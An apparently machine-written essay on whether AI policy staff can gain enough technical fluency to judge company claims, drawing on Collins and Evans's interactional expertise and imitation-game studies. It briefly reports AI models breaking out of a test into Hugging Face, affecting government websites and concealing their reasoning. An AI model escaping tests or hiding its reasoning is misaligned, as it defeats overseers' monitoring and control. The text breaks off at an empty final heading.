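# Technical fluency among AI policy staff: fellowships, AI safety institutes and what officials can judge

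## Why officials need to understand machine learning, and what kind of understanding is meant

Legislators' aides, committee staff, regulators' officials and diplomats do much of the work of artificial intelligence (AI) policy, and they depend on the companies that build the newest AI systems for most of what they know about those systems. The systems are made through machine learning, in which engineers adjust a very large set of numbers until the program performs well on examples, rather than writing the rules it follows. Few policy staff have done this work. Governments therefore need to know whether a person who cannot build a model can still understand it well enough to judge what its builders say about it.

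Officials have to judge technical claims in ordinary meetings. In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was preparing to brief the Trump administration and members of Congress on its next models. Its head of global public affairs, Chris Lehane, promised "some really interesting capabilities", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026). An aide at such a briefing may hear that the new model is far better than the last, that it is safe, or that it is dangerous. She has to decide on the spot what to ask, and afterwards what to tell her employer.

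Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes several programmes that now aim to teach congressional staff which questions to ask, which answers to distrust, and how to notice the politics in a claim that sounds neutral. Nobody expects staff to train a model. But where they lack this basic understanding, briefings sponsored by companies take its place, and those companies have money at stake. Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6m on lobbying in 2025, Google spent $16.5m, and Meta spent $26m.

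Distrusting AI executives is a poor substitute for understanding machine learning. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports lawmakers' complaint that these executives alternate between promising prosperity and warning of doom, sometimes in a single appearance. An official who cannot tell a measured result from a sales claim or a sincere fear has little except the speaker's tone to judge by.

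### What companies claim, and the tests behind it

Many of these statements rest on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can or will do. During an evaluation, software called a harness gives the model its tasks and tools, and the same model can score differently with a different harness. When a developer releases a model, it reports its tests in a document called a system card.

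AI models are often evaluated with benchmarks, which are standardized tests scored the same way for every model. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a recent one that the company Scale AI developed with the US government's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Scale tested roughly 30 models on 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The models got about half right, and the best got about 67%. Even when they recognised that a question had a possible harmful use, they answered most of the time. Someone could honestly report the result as "models are still mediocre at chemistry" or as "safeguards often fail", and an official who heard only one of these would miss the other finding.

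The two reports make different kinds of claim. A capability claim is about what a model can do. The chemistry scores are a capability claim that others could check, because the questions and the scoring exist. Lehane's promise of interesting capabilities is also a capability claim, but no result could contradict it.

A safety claim is about what harm a model will do, or help someone do, once people use it. It needs evidence about the safeguards and the likely users as well as about what the model can do. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* relayed an Axios report that staff at the two companies thought some unreleased models were too dangerous to release, and that some of these models had concealed how they reached their answers. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements. Most of this is anonymous and second-hand, but a claim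 that a model is too dangerous calls for the same questions as a claim that it is safe, namely what the testers did and what result would have changed their minds.

Some of the claims officials must judge are about past incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. Ten members of the House later pointed out that OpenAI had not known of the break-in for about a week, and wrote that Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Officials and companies also disagree about when incidents should be disclosed. Administration officials told Curi that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had met the president in late September without mentioning incidents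 in which the company's models affected government websites. Anthropic told officials on October 8 and published an account the next evening. The company says that it briefed the White House and the agencies once it had finished its reviews. Whether that was late depends on how long such a review takes, a technical question that few people in the White House or Congress could answer for themselves.

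Forecasts are claims about models that do not exist yet. In September 2026, Amodei urged AI companies to slow the pace at which their models improve, arguing largely from what he expected later models to do. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* includes his appeal among that month's warnings. Many of the claims about prosperity and doom that annoy lawmakers are also forecasts. In conversation, people mix forecasts with claims about existing models, so one of the more useful questions an aide can ask is whether the speaker has measured something or expects it.

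### Who has to decide what

A personal aide works for one legislator and usually covers several subjects. Congress is short of technical staff, and Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains congressional staff, told Transformer that aides come to him with "my boss wants to do something on AI" and no further direction. The aide decides what to recommend, such as signing a letter, asking a question at a hearing or supporting a bill. One bill before the House in September 2026 would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Before advising on it, an aide would want to know what that involves for a model already in use, and whether developers can do it today.

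Committee staff work on inquiries and legislation. After the Hugging Face break-in, Senator Josh Hawley, who leads a subcommittee with jurisdiction over disaster management, opened an investigation of OpenAI. The company replied that it had already published a detailed report, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*. A staff member then has to read that report and decide whether it answers the senator's questions or the subcommittee needs the underlying records.

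Officials at regulators decide whether a company's evidence meets a rule or justifies an order, and their mistakes cost money immediately. US export controls led Anthropic to disable two of its models temporarily in June 2026, Claims Journal reported, and OpenAI made significant changes to GPT-5.6 at the government's request before releasing it. Much of the American system is voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarises a September 2026 accord in which six companies promised audits and third-party evaluations. Officials who receive these audits have to judge whether the auditor tested the right thing.

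AI safety institutes, such as CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), are government bodies that test advanced models. Their evaluators have a different job because they run the tests themselves. They decide which tests to run, which harness to use, and how far the results support a conclusion about the model in use. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* compares the work with car safety, where government engineers crash cars with dummies inside, publish the data and set standards. AI companies, by contrast, agreed voluntarily to share details of their models with the American testers.

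A diplomat has to judge what her government can promise, request or believe. In July 2026 the Chinese startup Moonshot released a model that, according to press accounts, rivalled the best American ones. A diplomat who negotiates over chips needs to know how accurate that comparison is. She may also have to explain to an ally why its security specialists can or cannot use a new American model.

These decisions, except the evaluator's, are only partly technical. In *Expertise revisited II*, Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), sociologists at Cardiff University, divide any public decision about technology into a technical side and a political side. The technical side concerns what is true of the world, and only people with relevant expertise should have a say in it, while the political side concerns preferences and priorities, in which everyone with a stake should have a say. They hold that politicians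 may reject expert advice as long as they do not misrepresent how strongly the experts agree. Their example is Thabo Mbeki, who as president of South Africa declined to distribute antiretroviral drugs and cited disputes on the internet as proof that scientists were divided, when they were not. An aide who cannot judge for herself how far specialists agree can hardly keep her employer from making that error.

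### Doing the work and talking about it

Harry Collins and Robert Evans have spent two decades studying what such gauging requires. They start with the ordinary specialist, who has contributory expertise, which American Scientist (2008) summarises as enough skill and tacit knowledge to take full part in an activity. In machine learning, a researcher who can train a model or design an evaluation has this expertise.

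Tacit knowledge is know-how that people cannot put into words. Collins's usual example is riding a bicycle, as in Scientific American's *Scientists Know Better Than You*. An experienced evaluator uses tacit knowledge when she reads a few records of a model's failed attempts and suspects a broken tool in the harness, well before she can explain why.

The most important term for policy staff is interactional expertise. Collins and Evans (2015) argue in *Expertise Revisited I* that a community needs both practice and talk to create a specialist language, but an individual can learn that language from talk alone. Someone who learns it this way will not be able to do the work, but their understanding, when tested in conversation, can be as good as a practitioner's for technical judgement. Collins and Evans call the strongest version of this claim a bold conjecture that may be wrong, and they have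 tried it in imitation games, blind tests in which specialists try to tell an outsider's answers from a colleague's. Managers of technical projects, grant reviewers and the better specialist journalists all rely on interactional expertise, and their position is close to that of policy staff.

An argument from 2000 illustrates the standard. Collins, who is not a physicist, had by then spent several years among scientists trying to detect gravitational waves. Barry Barish, the director of their LIGO project, told him that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the level the 4-kilometre detectors required, and that the hundredfold increase in length would supply the rest of the sensitivity. Although this would sound conclusive to most readers, Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which the large detectors would need to get enough light. It had not. Collins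 then asked whether some noise could depend on the configuration. "Of course," said Barish, though he regarded such noise as a tedious technical matter and not a fundamental obstacle.

Suppose a company tells an official that its new model scored far higher than the old one on a programming test. She asks whether both models ran in the same harness with the same number of attempts, then asks about whatever the answer leaves open. She could not have run the test herself, but she can see what a given answer fails to settle and keep questioning. Interactional expertise in machine learning, or fluency for short, means this ability.

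Fluency does not confer authority over the result. Collins accepted that Barish would act on his own judgement and take responsibility for it, and that nothing depended on what a sociologist thought. But he suspected that the views of people in his position might deserve more weight if the physics ever affected public health, because working scientists tend to gloss over remaining uncertainty to reach conclusions that people can act on. Fluent officials might help in the same way with a system card, by asking about doubts that its writers had already discounted.

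### Why reading, or a degree in another science, is not enough

Collins and Evans, in *Rethinking Expertise*, rank kinds of knowledge by how much tacit knowledge they draw on. *Spot the physicist*, a Physics World review of the book, describes the lower levels: "beer-mat" knowledge that wins a pub quiz, then what a person learns from good journalism and popular books, then acquaintance with the research papers. An aide can reach all of these levels by reading, and can use words such as "harness" correctly, but may still be unable to ask a follow-up question.

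Reading can even mislead people, because a clear explanation makes them feel they understand more than they do. Collins made this point to his own readers by pausing his argument about LIGO and inviting them to guess his next move. Research papers pose another problem, because every field publishes some that aren't credible, and specialists learn from one another which to ignore. In 1996 Joseph Weber published a paper linking his early claims of gravitational waves to bursts of gamma rays. It looked like any other paper, but gravitational-wave physicists ignored it.

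Caring about a subject does not make someone an expert in it. Collins and Evans test definitions of expertise against the case of parents who rejected the MMR vaccine. These parents had strong views and the largest possible stake, but no contact with the specialists, from whom they would have learned which studies to believe. An official who has followed AI closely for a year through news and podcasts is closer to their position than she may think. Classroom teaching does not make her an expert either, because the science it covers differs from what researchers at the frontier are currently arguing about.

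It is harder to judge how much a degree in another science helps. Collins told Scientific American that scientists who leave their own field become like laypeople. The Physics World reviewer disagrees, arguing that a physicist from a different specialism would referee a paper on gravitational waves better than a fluent sociologist, because the physicist knows mathematics and has long practice with instruments and data. For a policy office, this objection is at least partly right. A physicist who reads a system card may well notice that a sample is too small to support the conclusion, which a fluent official without statistics could miss. But unless somebody in the field has told her, she will not know that a test has circulated so widely that models have in effect learned it. Scale's head of policy gives this contamination of tests as one reason for governments to hold their own. Collins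 and colleagues accept that expertise from one field can contribute to another, provided the expert also becomes fluent in the new field. A physicist or chemist who joins a policy office therefore still has to learn how people who build and test models talk.

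## How fluency is acquired, tested and lost

### Learning by conversation

The best-documented case of someone learning to talk a science without practising it is that of the sociologist Harry Collins. He first interviewed gravitational-wave physicists in 1972, for his doctorate, and met them only occasionally over the next two decades. From the mid-1990s he went to nearly every conference and workshop they held, and for about ten years he spent more time with them than with any other group, including other sociologists. Collins (2017), in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*, recalls discussing physics with them over coffee and meals and doing a pretty good job of it, although he could not do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help to build the apparatus.

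Collins's accounts suggest how such learning goes. Newcomers begin by asking specialists what they mean. Later they offer opinions of their own, and the specialists tell them where they are wrong. Collins and Evans mention that Collins once tried to work out some principles of data analysis for himself, disagreed with the physicists and ended up in a heated argument. They call the attempt futile and perhaps misguided, but an argument like that can correct the false sense of understanding that reading leaves. Eventually the learner can also judge other people's answers, which Collins considers nearly as good a sign of understanding as giving the right answer oneself.

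Conversation matters because researchers settle many questions before anyone writes them down. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) argue that new scientific knowledge forms mostly in speech, inside closed groups of specialists, and that other researchers rarely cite most of what is published. They count emails and text messages as conversation only between people who already know each other in person. By this reasoning, an aide who joins a researchers' mailing list without having met any of them will understand the words but miss much of their meaning.

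People who stay outside these groups also tend to be too sure of themselves. Harry Collins says in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015) that the further someone is from the scientific work, the more decisively perfect or wrong it looks. An official who knows a benchmark only from a briefing may therefore trust or dismiss it completely, which the people who built it would not do.

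Policy staff may be tempted to ask a chatbot when researchers have no time to talk. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) modified language models to prioritize fringe physics papers, including some on gravitational waves, and compared the models' answers with those of specialists. They concluded that fringe material could easily influence the models. Because they steered the models on purpose, the experiment is better evidence of how easily someone can mislead a chatbot than of how often an ordinary one is wrong. Collins and Thorne's objection would apply even to an unmodified chatbot, because it has learned from written text and not from conversation among researchers.

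Collins and Evans set no minimum amount of contact for interactional expertise. Their examples range from lifelong immersion, as when blind people grow up among the sighted, through Collins's ten years, to the one or two years of an ordinary fieldworker. They ask anyone who claims this expertise to state plainly how long they spent and with whom. They also leave open how much faster people learn if they can watch or try the work while they talk about it. An aide who covers several subjects will not get ten years with researchers, so a policy office most needs to know how little contact is enough and how much watching or trying the work would speed up learning.

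### Games in which outsiders pose as insiders

Collins and his colleagues adapted their imitation games from the parlour game that inspired Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. *The Imitation Game and the Nature of Mixed Methods* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2017) describes the basic version. A judge from one social group types questions to two hidden people. One belongs to the judge's group and answers naturally, while the other is from another group and pretends to belong. The judge invents the questions, usually six to eight, then decides who is who, rates her confidence and gives her reasons.

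In some of the earliest experiments, colour-blind people posed as people with normal colour vision, and the judges could not tell them apart. The researchers, quoted in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008), explained that colour-blind people have spent their whole lives among people who talk about colour. The team also ran games on perfect pitch. Collins, Evans and colleagues concluded in *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006) that people who had long been immersed in a group's language could pass as its members, and that people without that immersion gave themselves away.

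A later study of blindness measured the same idea by running the game in both directions. Blind people posing as sighted had a pass rate of 86%, compared with 13% for sighted people posing as blind. To calculate the pass rate, the researchers subtract wrong guesses from right ones, divide by all guesses, and subtract the result from one. The pass rate is therefore 100% when judges are right half the time, as they would be by chance. If every judge made a definite choice, the judges were right about 57% of the time when blind people posed as sighted, and more than 90% of the time when sighted people posed as blind. Blind people hear sighted people talk every day, but most sighted people seldom hear blind people talk about being blind.

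Few policy staff have grown up among machine-learning researchers, so a closer comparison is with people who meet a group through their job. The evidence here is weaker. Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021), in *The Modified Imitation Game*, recruited 39 sighted specialists who help blind people get around safely and had done so for an average of 13 years. They read descriptions of crossing a street, some by blind people and some by sighted people pretending to be blind, and judged which were genuine. On a scale where zero means guessing, blind judges scored 0.94, the specialists 0.68, and sighted people with little contact with the blind 0.44. The specialists' higher score than other sighted people is what one would expect if immersion works, but the difference was not statistically significant.

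The design may have hidden part of their advantage, since judges could not ask questions. The genuine descriptions were also nearly twice as long as the imitations, a clue that anyone could use. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, sighted judges spotted blind people posing as sighted more often than chance.

Collins took his own test in the mid-2000s. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, and Collins and another gravitational-wave physicist answered them. Nine other physicists then received the two sets of answers without names. Seven said they could not tell which answers were Collins's, and two picked Collins as the real physicist. The organisers had excluded mathematical questions and personal ones, such as who had supervised the respondent's doctorate, and edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style.

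The Physics World reviewer thought the ban on mathematics conceded too much, and an experimental gravitational-wave physicist he consulted said mathematics was central to his work. The ban matters less for policy staff, since nobody at a briefing asks an aide to do a derivation. It would matter if a company's claim depended on a statistical argument that an official had to follow herself.

The test's small size is a bigger worry. It compared one outsider with one specialist on seven questions, and all nine judges read the same answers, so their judgments were not nine separate trials. A judge's failure to tell two people apart also doesn't prove that they are equally good. In *Who are you?* (2026), interrogators picked out the real person in 17 of 30 imitation games about personal identity (57%). With so few games, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 73%, so the interrogators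 may have been purely guessing or may have been fairly good at detection.

### The eight-question test

By 2015 Collins was attending at most about one meeting a year and suspected that his knowledge had faded, so he arranged a harder test. B. S. Sathyaprakash, a gravitational-wave physicist at Cardiff, wrote eight new questions, including what kinds of noise engineers could reduce by building a detector underground and cooling it, and how sensitivity would change at different frequencies if the laser were ten times as powerful.

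Nine people answered. Besides Collins there were three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work and had met tests of this sort before. The markers received all 72 answers in random order. They gave each answer four points if its writer seemed to know gravitational-wave physics, three for understanding it, two for being unconvincing and one for not knowing it, so that a perfect total was 32. These were the average totals:

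| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 informed social scientists | Marked by 2 other social scientists | Marked by 2 physicists from other fields | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 22 | 23 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 18 | 28 |
| 3 physicists in nearby fields | 19 | 23 | 17 | 18 | 13 |
| 2 informed social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 11 |

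The specialists scored Collins two points below their colleagues and six above the physicists from down the corridor, whose answers averaged 2.4 points each, not far above "unconvincing". The two-point gap could easily be luck, since it compares Collins with only three people. The six-point gap is harder to explain by luck.

For policy staff, the markers are at least as interesting as the people they marked, because officials spend more time judging answers than giving them. The two social scientists with no special knowledge gave everyone between 17 and 20, so they did not distinguish a specialist from a fluent outsider or a bluffer. The two physicists from other fields did little better. One rated the specialists well above everybody else, including Collins, and the other gave all four groups nearly the same mark. The informed social scientists rated the specialists and Collins clearly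 above the rest. People with that background scored only 17 when they wrote answers themselves, so people may be able to recognise a good answer some time before they can produce one. That would be good news for officials, though the evidence comes from two markers.

The best scorer of the three nearby physicists later told Collins that the answers had come from seminars by gravitational-wave researchers, papers read for peer-review and policy committees, and articles at about the level of Scientific American. Being an experimental astronomer also helped this physicist understand some of the questions about noise. Policy staff rely on much the same kinds of sources, namely presentations, committee papers and good journalism, but most of them have no laboratory experience. Collins had also spent years in informal argument with the people who did the work, which the astronomer apparently had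 not.

### How fluency fades

Collins gave himself a mark of 28 and the real specialists 23, and when he looked into the difference he found that it was partly because his knowledge was out of date. The clearest case was the question about going underground. He had written that the main reason was to escape gravity gradients, which are small changes in the gravitational pull on a detector's mirrors. He thought wind caused most of them by changing the density of the air, and that a shallow tunnel would avoid the problem. The physicists answered differently, and he marked them down.

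His answer had been correct ten years earlier. Since then, physicists had found that the air had little effect and that the serious problem was tiny ripples in the ground, which only a much deeper tunnel would reduce. Few of them were considering digging that deep, because they could compensate in other ways. Collins had missed the change, and he had to make many inquiries to discover that he was the one who was wrong. Nothing in his own experience had warned him, because an outdated answer feels the same as a correct one to the person giving it.

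He thought a short conversation would have filled most of these technical gaps. But he had also lost some of his sense of whom to take seriously, which takes years to rebuild. He went through the emails he had kept from the first two days after physicists detected a gravitational wave in 2015, and he more or less knew 20 of the 45 people who had written them. He estimated that he would have known about 40 a few years earlier.

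In machine learning, knowledge can go out of date much faster. Collins and Thorne recall that ChatGPT failed an altered version of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a prize behind one of three doors, in 2023, but that language models were getting it right about a year later. An official who had learned in 2023 that chatbots could not cope with such puzzles would soon have been as wrong as Collins was about the wind. She could also easily have credited the change to better reasoning, whereas Collins and Thorne attribute it to new written material about the puzzle or to corrections by hand.

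This is only one puzzle, and facts about what models can do probably go out of date faster than an understanding of how tests go wrong. An official who has learned to ask about the harness will still find the question useful next year. But if Collins could miss a change of this kind while attending a meeting every year, an official who takes one good course and then returns to other work should expect her knowledge of current models to be outdated within months. Short, regular conversations with researchers would probably serve her better than a longer course with no follow-up.

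### Can talk really be enough?

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can understand a practice without taking part in it. Hubert Dreyfus argued from the 1960s onward that computers would never have human-like intelligence without bodies that let them experience the world as people do. Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, similarly argued that Collins misunderstood the body's role in knowledge. If these philosophers are right, an official who has never trained a model lacks some of the experience that gives researchers' words their meaning.

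Collins (2004), in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, argues that a community's language depends on the bodies of its members, but that one person can learn the language without having the same kind of body. In his earlier example, a society of talking lions would have no word for a chair like ours, because lions' knees do not bend as ours do, but a talking cub that grew up among people could learn what chairs are. His human example is the neurologist Oliver Sacks's patient Madeleine, who was severely disabled from birth but spoke fluently.

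Evan Selinger replied that Madeleine still had a body, with a front and a back, and could build on that. Collins answered that, in that case, a person evidently does not need much of a body to learn from conversation. Collins and Evans admit that the example is not strong, because Sacks was writing for a different purpose. They also think their bold conjecture needs changing for people whose conditions affected their early brain development.

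Rodrigo Ribeiro and a co-author, Lima, raised a more practical version of the objection, arguing that deep understanding needs practice. Collins and Evans (2016) replied in *A thousand words is worth a picture*. They had already answered similar findings of Ribeiro's by pointing out that people who spend more time around the work usually also spend more time talking to those who do it, so their better understanding could come from the talk. That is fair, but Collins himself spent years around laboratories and detectors, so his own understanding may have come partly from being near the work. A policy office doesn't need to settle the question, because an official who sits beside evaluators while they run a test gets some practice and a lot of conversation, and she benefits whichever of the two improves understanding.

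Other critics accept the idea of interactional expertise but dispute its limits. *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise* (Goddiksen, 2014) finds the definitions inconsistent and needlessly vague, and Collins and Evans concede that they have never properly worked out how interactional expertise relates to contributory expertise. Plaisance and Kennedy (2014) argue in *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise* for a broader concept that includes anyone who can talk interestingly and productively with specialists, because this would bring more kinds of people and knowledge into technical decisions. They also object that the imitation game sets an impossibly high standard.

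Collins and Evans agree that most people with some interactional expertise would fail a real game, and say they never made passing one a condition. But they refuse to loosen the definition, and warn against an "interactional expertise lite" that people could claim just for being engaged and articulate. For policy staff, they have the better argument. Many aides can already hold an interesting conversation with a researcher, and company lobbyists are happy to talk to them too. An office needs to know whether the aide would notice a bad answer, and the broader definition does not help it find out.

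### A test for policy staff

An imitation game could help an office find out how fluent its staff are. Cardiff University has suggested using the method to measure what interns learn about an organisation and how well managers understand what goes on in its different parts. Researchers have also run games to see how well dietitians and other medical practitioners can take the perspective of patients with chronic conditions. Like policy staff, these clinicians make decisions about something they know largely from what other people tell them.

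For policy staff, the insiders would be people who design and run evaluations. A few of them would write questions that require judgement but no code or mathematics. They might ask, "A model failed a task in nine of ten attempts. When would you report that it cannot do the task?" Someone who knows only the vocabulary will probably say that a 10% success rate is low. A fluent official would want to know whether a real user could keep trying until it worked, and whether the nine failures had a single cause, such as a broken tool in the harness.

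Officials and practising evaluators would answer these questions, and a separate panel of evaluators would mark the answers on Collins's four-point scale without knowing who wrote them. The test would also need two comparison groups. Computer-science graduates who have never worked on evaluations would take the place of the nearby physicists, and aides with no special training would show how much people learn from ordinary reading. Everyone would have to answer in a supervised room or out loud, since otherwise the panel might be marking a chatbot's answers.

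The officials should then mark a mixed set of answers themselves, some written by evaluators and some by outsiders who sound plausible. This is closer to what they do at work. However well an official writes, if she gives everyone the same mark, as the uninformed social scientists did, she is not ready to judge a company's briefing on her own.

The main obstacle is the number of participants needed. As a rule of thumb, Collins and colleagues find that a difference of 10 to 15 percentage points in the pass rate is statistically significant only with about 200 completed dialogues. They save effort by collecting questions and genuine answers once, giving the questions to about 200 pretenders, and sending the resulting dialogues to some 50 judges, who read eight each. Few governments could find 50 judges, even for an afternoon. A smaller test would still reveal large differences, such as the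 one between Collins and the nearby physicists, and an office could repeat it every six months to see how quickly its staff fall behind. It would need new questions each time, because the old answers may no longer be correct.

A record of which questions people failed would be more useful than a pass mark. Collins and Evans advise anyone who would fail an imitation game to ask what kind of question they got wrong, and whether that gap undermines their work. An aide who cannot explain how engineers train a model may still be able to question a company well about its tests, but one who accepts a confident, wrong answer about the harness needs more time with evaluators before she advises anyone on a system card.

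## What aides, officials and diplomats learn on the job

Few policy staff ever spend even a month among people who build and test models. Most learn about AI at work, from colleagues, briefings, short courses and now chatbots, while also handling several other subjects. How much they learn depends largely on whom they can ask and how often.

### How knowledge reaches a legislator

In the US Congress, technical knowledge usually starts with committee staff. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran’s office a sign Congress is...*, explains that they write briefings for the committee's members, and each member's personal aides then interpret them and fit them to the member's priorities. A company's account of a test may pass through two aides before it reaches the legislator. If the legislator wants to know which test harness the company used, the personal aide has to ask the committee aide,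 who may never have asked the company.

Irwin reported in October 2026 that no member of the House appeared to employ a personal aide who worked only on AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, planned to hire the first for the Congress that begins in January 2027. He told her that in every other office, the person who deals with AI also covers other subjects. Moran calls the post a fellowship, but he is recruiting for it himself rather than through an outside programme. He wants someone with expertise in AI, policy research or national security, so the new fellow may not arrive technically fluent but would have time to become so.

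Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the programme for a course Stanford University held in August 2026, includes biographies of 24 congressional staff, which give an idea of their other duties. The adviser who leads on AI for Representative Sara Jacobs also covers energy, the environment, agriculture, transportation and infrastructure. Jacobs is one of two Democrats who have floated a bill that combines a shutdown requirement for AI models with incident reporting, so this adviser may have to work out what both would involve while covering those other subjects.

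None of the biographies mentions a degree in computer science, but some of these people have had a lot of contact with the subject. Representative Jay Obernolte's aide studied international relations and medieval history. He then helped the House's AI task force with its hearings and final report, and he now deals regularly with agencies, companies and academics on AI bills. Senator Mike Rounds has an AI policy adviser who used to help businesses adopt the technology. (Irwin's count covered only the House.)

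Staff also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Representative Bob Latta's aide on AI previously worked on AI policy for the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Someone with that background can call a former colleague to find out what a briefing left out, which most aides in members' personal offices can't do.

The party in power hires most committee staff, so an election can take away an office's best source of advice. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and will do most of the hiring in 2027. Moran will then be in the minority, and he has no seat on the committees that handle most major AI bills, so his new fellow may have few people inside Congress to learn from. As recently as October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, had not ruled out a select panel on AI, which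 could let a group of staff specialize in the subject. Some incoming committee leaders were reportedly lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions.

### What surveys of staff measure

Many aides don't stay in Congress long enough to learn a subject slowly. In the Congressional Capacity Survey, which political scientists ran in 2017 and 2019, the average staff member had served 3.1 years, and 43% planned to leave by the end of the Congress then in session. The average legislative aide worked on between two and six issue areas every day. Staff who had served longer knew more about procedure and important policy topics, including topics outside their own assignments.

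That last result may mean that people learn a subject by spending time among those who discuss it, or that people who know more are more likely to stay. An aide who started in 2017 and stayed for the average time would have left before ChatGPT was released, so the survey is better evidence of how Congress employs people than of what its staff know about AI.

The Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises Congress on how to run itself, has surveyed senior staff several times about access to expertise. In its 2016 survey, 81% called access to good nonpartisan expertise very important, but only 24% were very satisfied with their access (Brennan Center for Justice, 2023). Satisfaction seems to have improved since then. *State of the Congress 2024* (Goldschmidt, 2024) reports that the share who were very satisfied rose by 20 percentage points between 2022 and 2023, and gives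 much of the credit to a House committee on modernising Congress.

The improvement may be real, but only 138 of the roughly 2,723 people the foundation invited (5%) completed the 2023 survey. Chiefs of staff with strong views about Congress, or with time to spare, may have been more likely to reply. The percentages also leave out people who gave neutral or "don't know" answers. Of those who took a view, 81% felt overwhelmed by their jobs, and 54% were satisfied that staff had adequate knowledge and skills.

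The main problem here is that being satisfied with expertise is different from having it, and a larger sample wouldn't fix that. An aide could be very satisfied with a clear, friendly briefing that misled her, and she would be less satisfied after a difficult hour with an evaluator who showed her how much of it was wrong.

More recent surveys cover AI but still do not test knowledge. HillFaith's *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid for AI Regulation* (2026) reports polling by CNCT Capitol Pulse in which 57% of aides preferred a mixture of federal and state rules on AI. In earlier polling by the same firm, more than half used AI at work regularly or sometimes. HillFaith, a religious ministry for congressional staff, gives no sample size in its press release. Regular users probably learn something about how chatbots fail, but they may never learn how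 chatbots are tested.

People who train the staff see their skills more closely, but they also stand to gain from more training. Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that teaches congressional offices to use AI, told a House subcommittee in 2026 that at every session she had given, staff said they felt behind and did not know what the rules allowed (*Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch’s Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*). She was asking for $1 million to set up a new training office. An account of POPVOX's training published by AEI, a think tank, describes a wider range, from staff who are very comfortable with AI to some who have never used it.

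The House began offering its own training, delivered by Microsoft, in February 2026. Like POPVOX's sessions, it is meant to help staff use AI tools in their work. Congress could learn more about aides' technical fluency by showing a few hundred of them the same company briefing and asking what each would want to know next.

### About sixteen hours in a classroom

Stanford's boot camp is one of the better-known attempts to teach congressional staff about AI itself. Over three days in August 2026, participants could attend 15 sessions totalling 15.5 hours, as well as dinners with speakers and visits to a robotics centre and an accelerator laboratory. The sessions covered data, chips, health care, schools, energy, national security and the law. One hour each was spent on making AI safe and robust, on governance, and on agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own.

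This is a reasonable programme for the people who came. Fewer than half of the biographies mention AI as part of the person's job, and others list work on health, energy or government spending. A health aide may get more from an hour on how AI works in hospitals than from an explanation of why a test harness changes a model's score. But someone who has to question a company about its tests would get only an hour or two on anything close to testing.

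Georgetown University's McCourt School of Public Policy spreads a similar amount of teaching over the spring. Its *Congressional Technology & Policy Fellowship* met on Fridays from 4:30 to 7 pm between March 20 and May 1, 2026. The school calls it a six-week programme, but those dates include seven Fridays, so participants got either 15 or 17.5 hours. Although it is called a fellowship, it is a course for people who already work in Congress. It covers how technology can make a law succeed or fail once agencies implement it, which is useful to anyone who drafts bills, but it does not teach machine learning. MIT also runs a seminar on AI for senior staff, and papers of the House Committee on Ethics (2026) include an invitation to it from February 2026.

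An ordinary sociological fieldworker spends a year or two with specialists, and Collins spent far longer. A fieldworker who talks with them for ten hours a week, 50 weeks a year, gets 500 hours in the first year, more than 30 times what the boot camp offers.

The comparison makes the boot camp look better than it is, because participants spend most of their time there listening. If a one-hour session leaves 30 minutes for questions, 24 participants get 75 seconds each. That is enough time for an aide to ask whether a test was fair, but not to hear the answer, suggest what might be wrong with it and find out whether her suggestion makes sense.

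Courses like these may help most through the people participants meet. The Foundation for American Innovation, for instance, supports a network for senior policymakers that includes dinners, sessions with experts and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies, according to Transformer. An aide who meets a researcher at a dinner and then calls her for an hour every week would exceed the boot camp's total hours in about four months, and would hear about new results as they came in. But if all the aide's new contacts work for AI companies, the aide will mostly learn those companies' views.

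Neither university seems to test what participants learn. Stanford's agenda includes no test, and Georgetown gives participants a certificate of completion. Either could ask participants to grade a mix of correct and incorrect answers before the course and again some months after it.

### Congress's own experts

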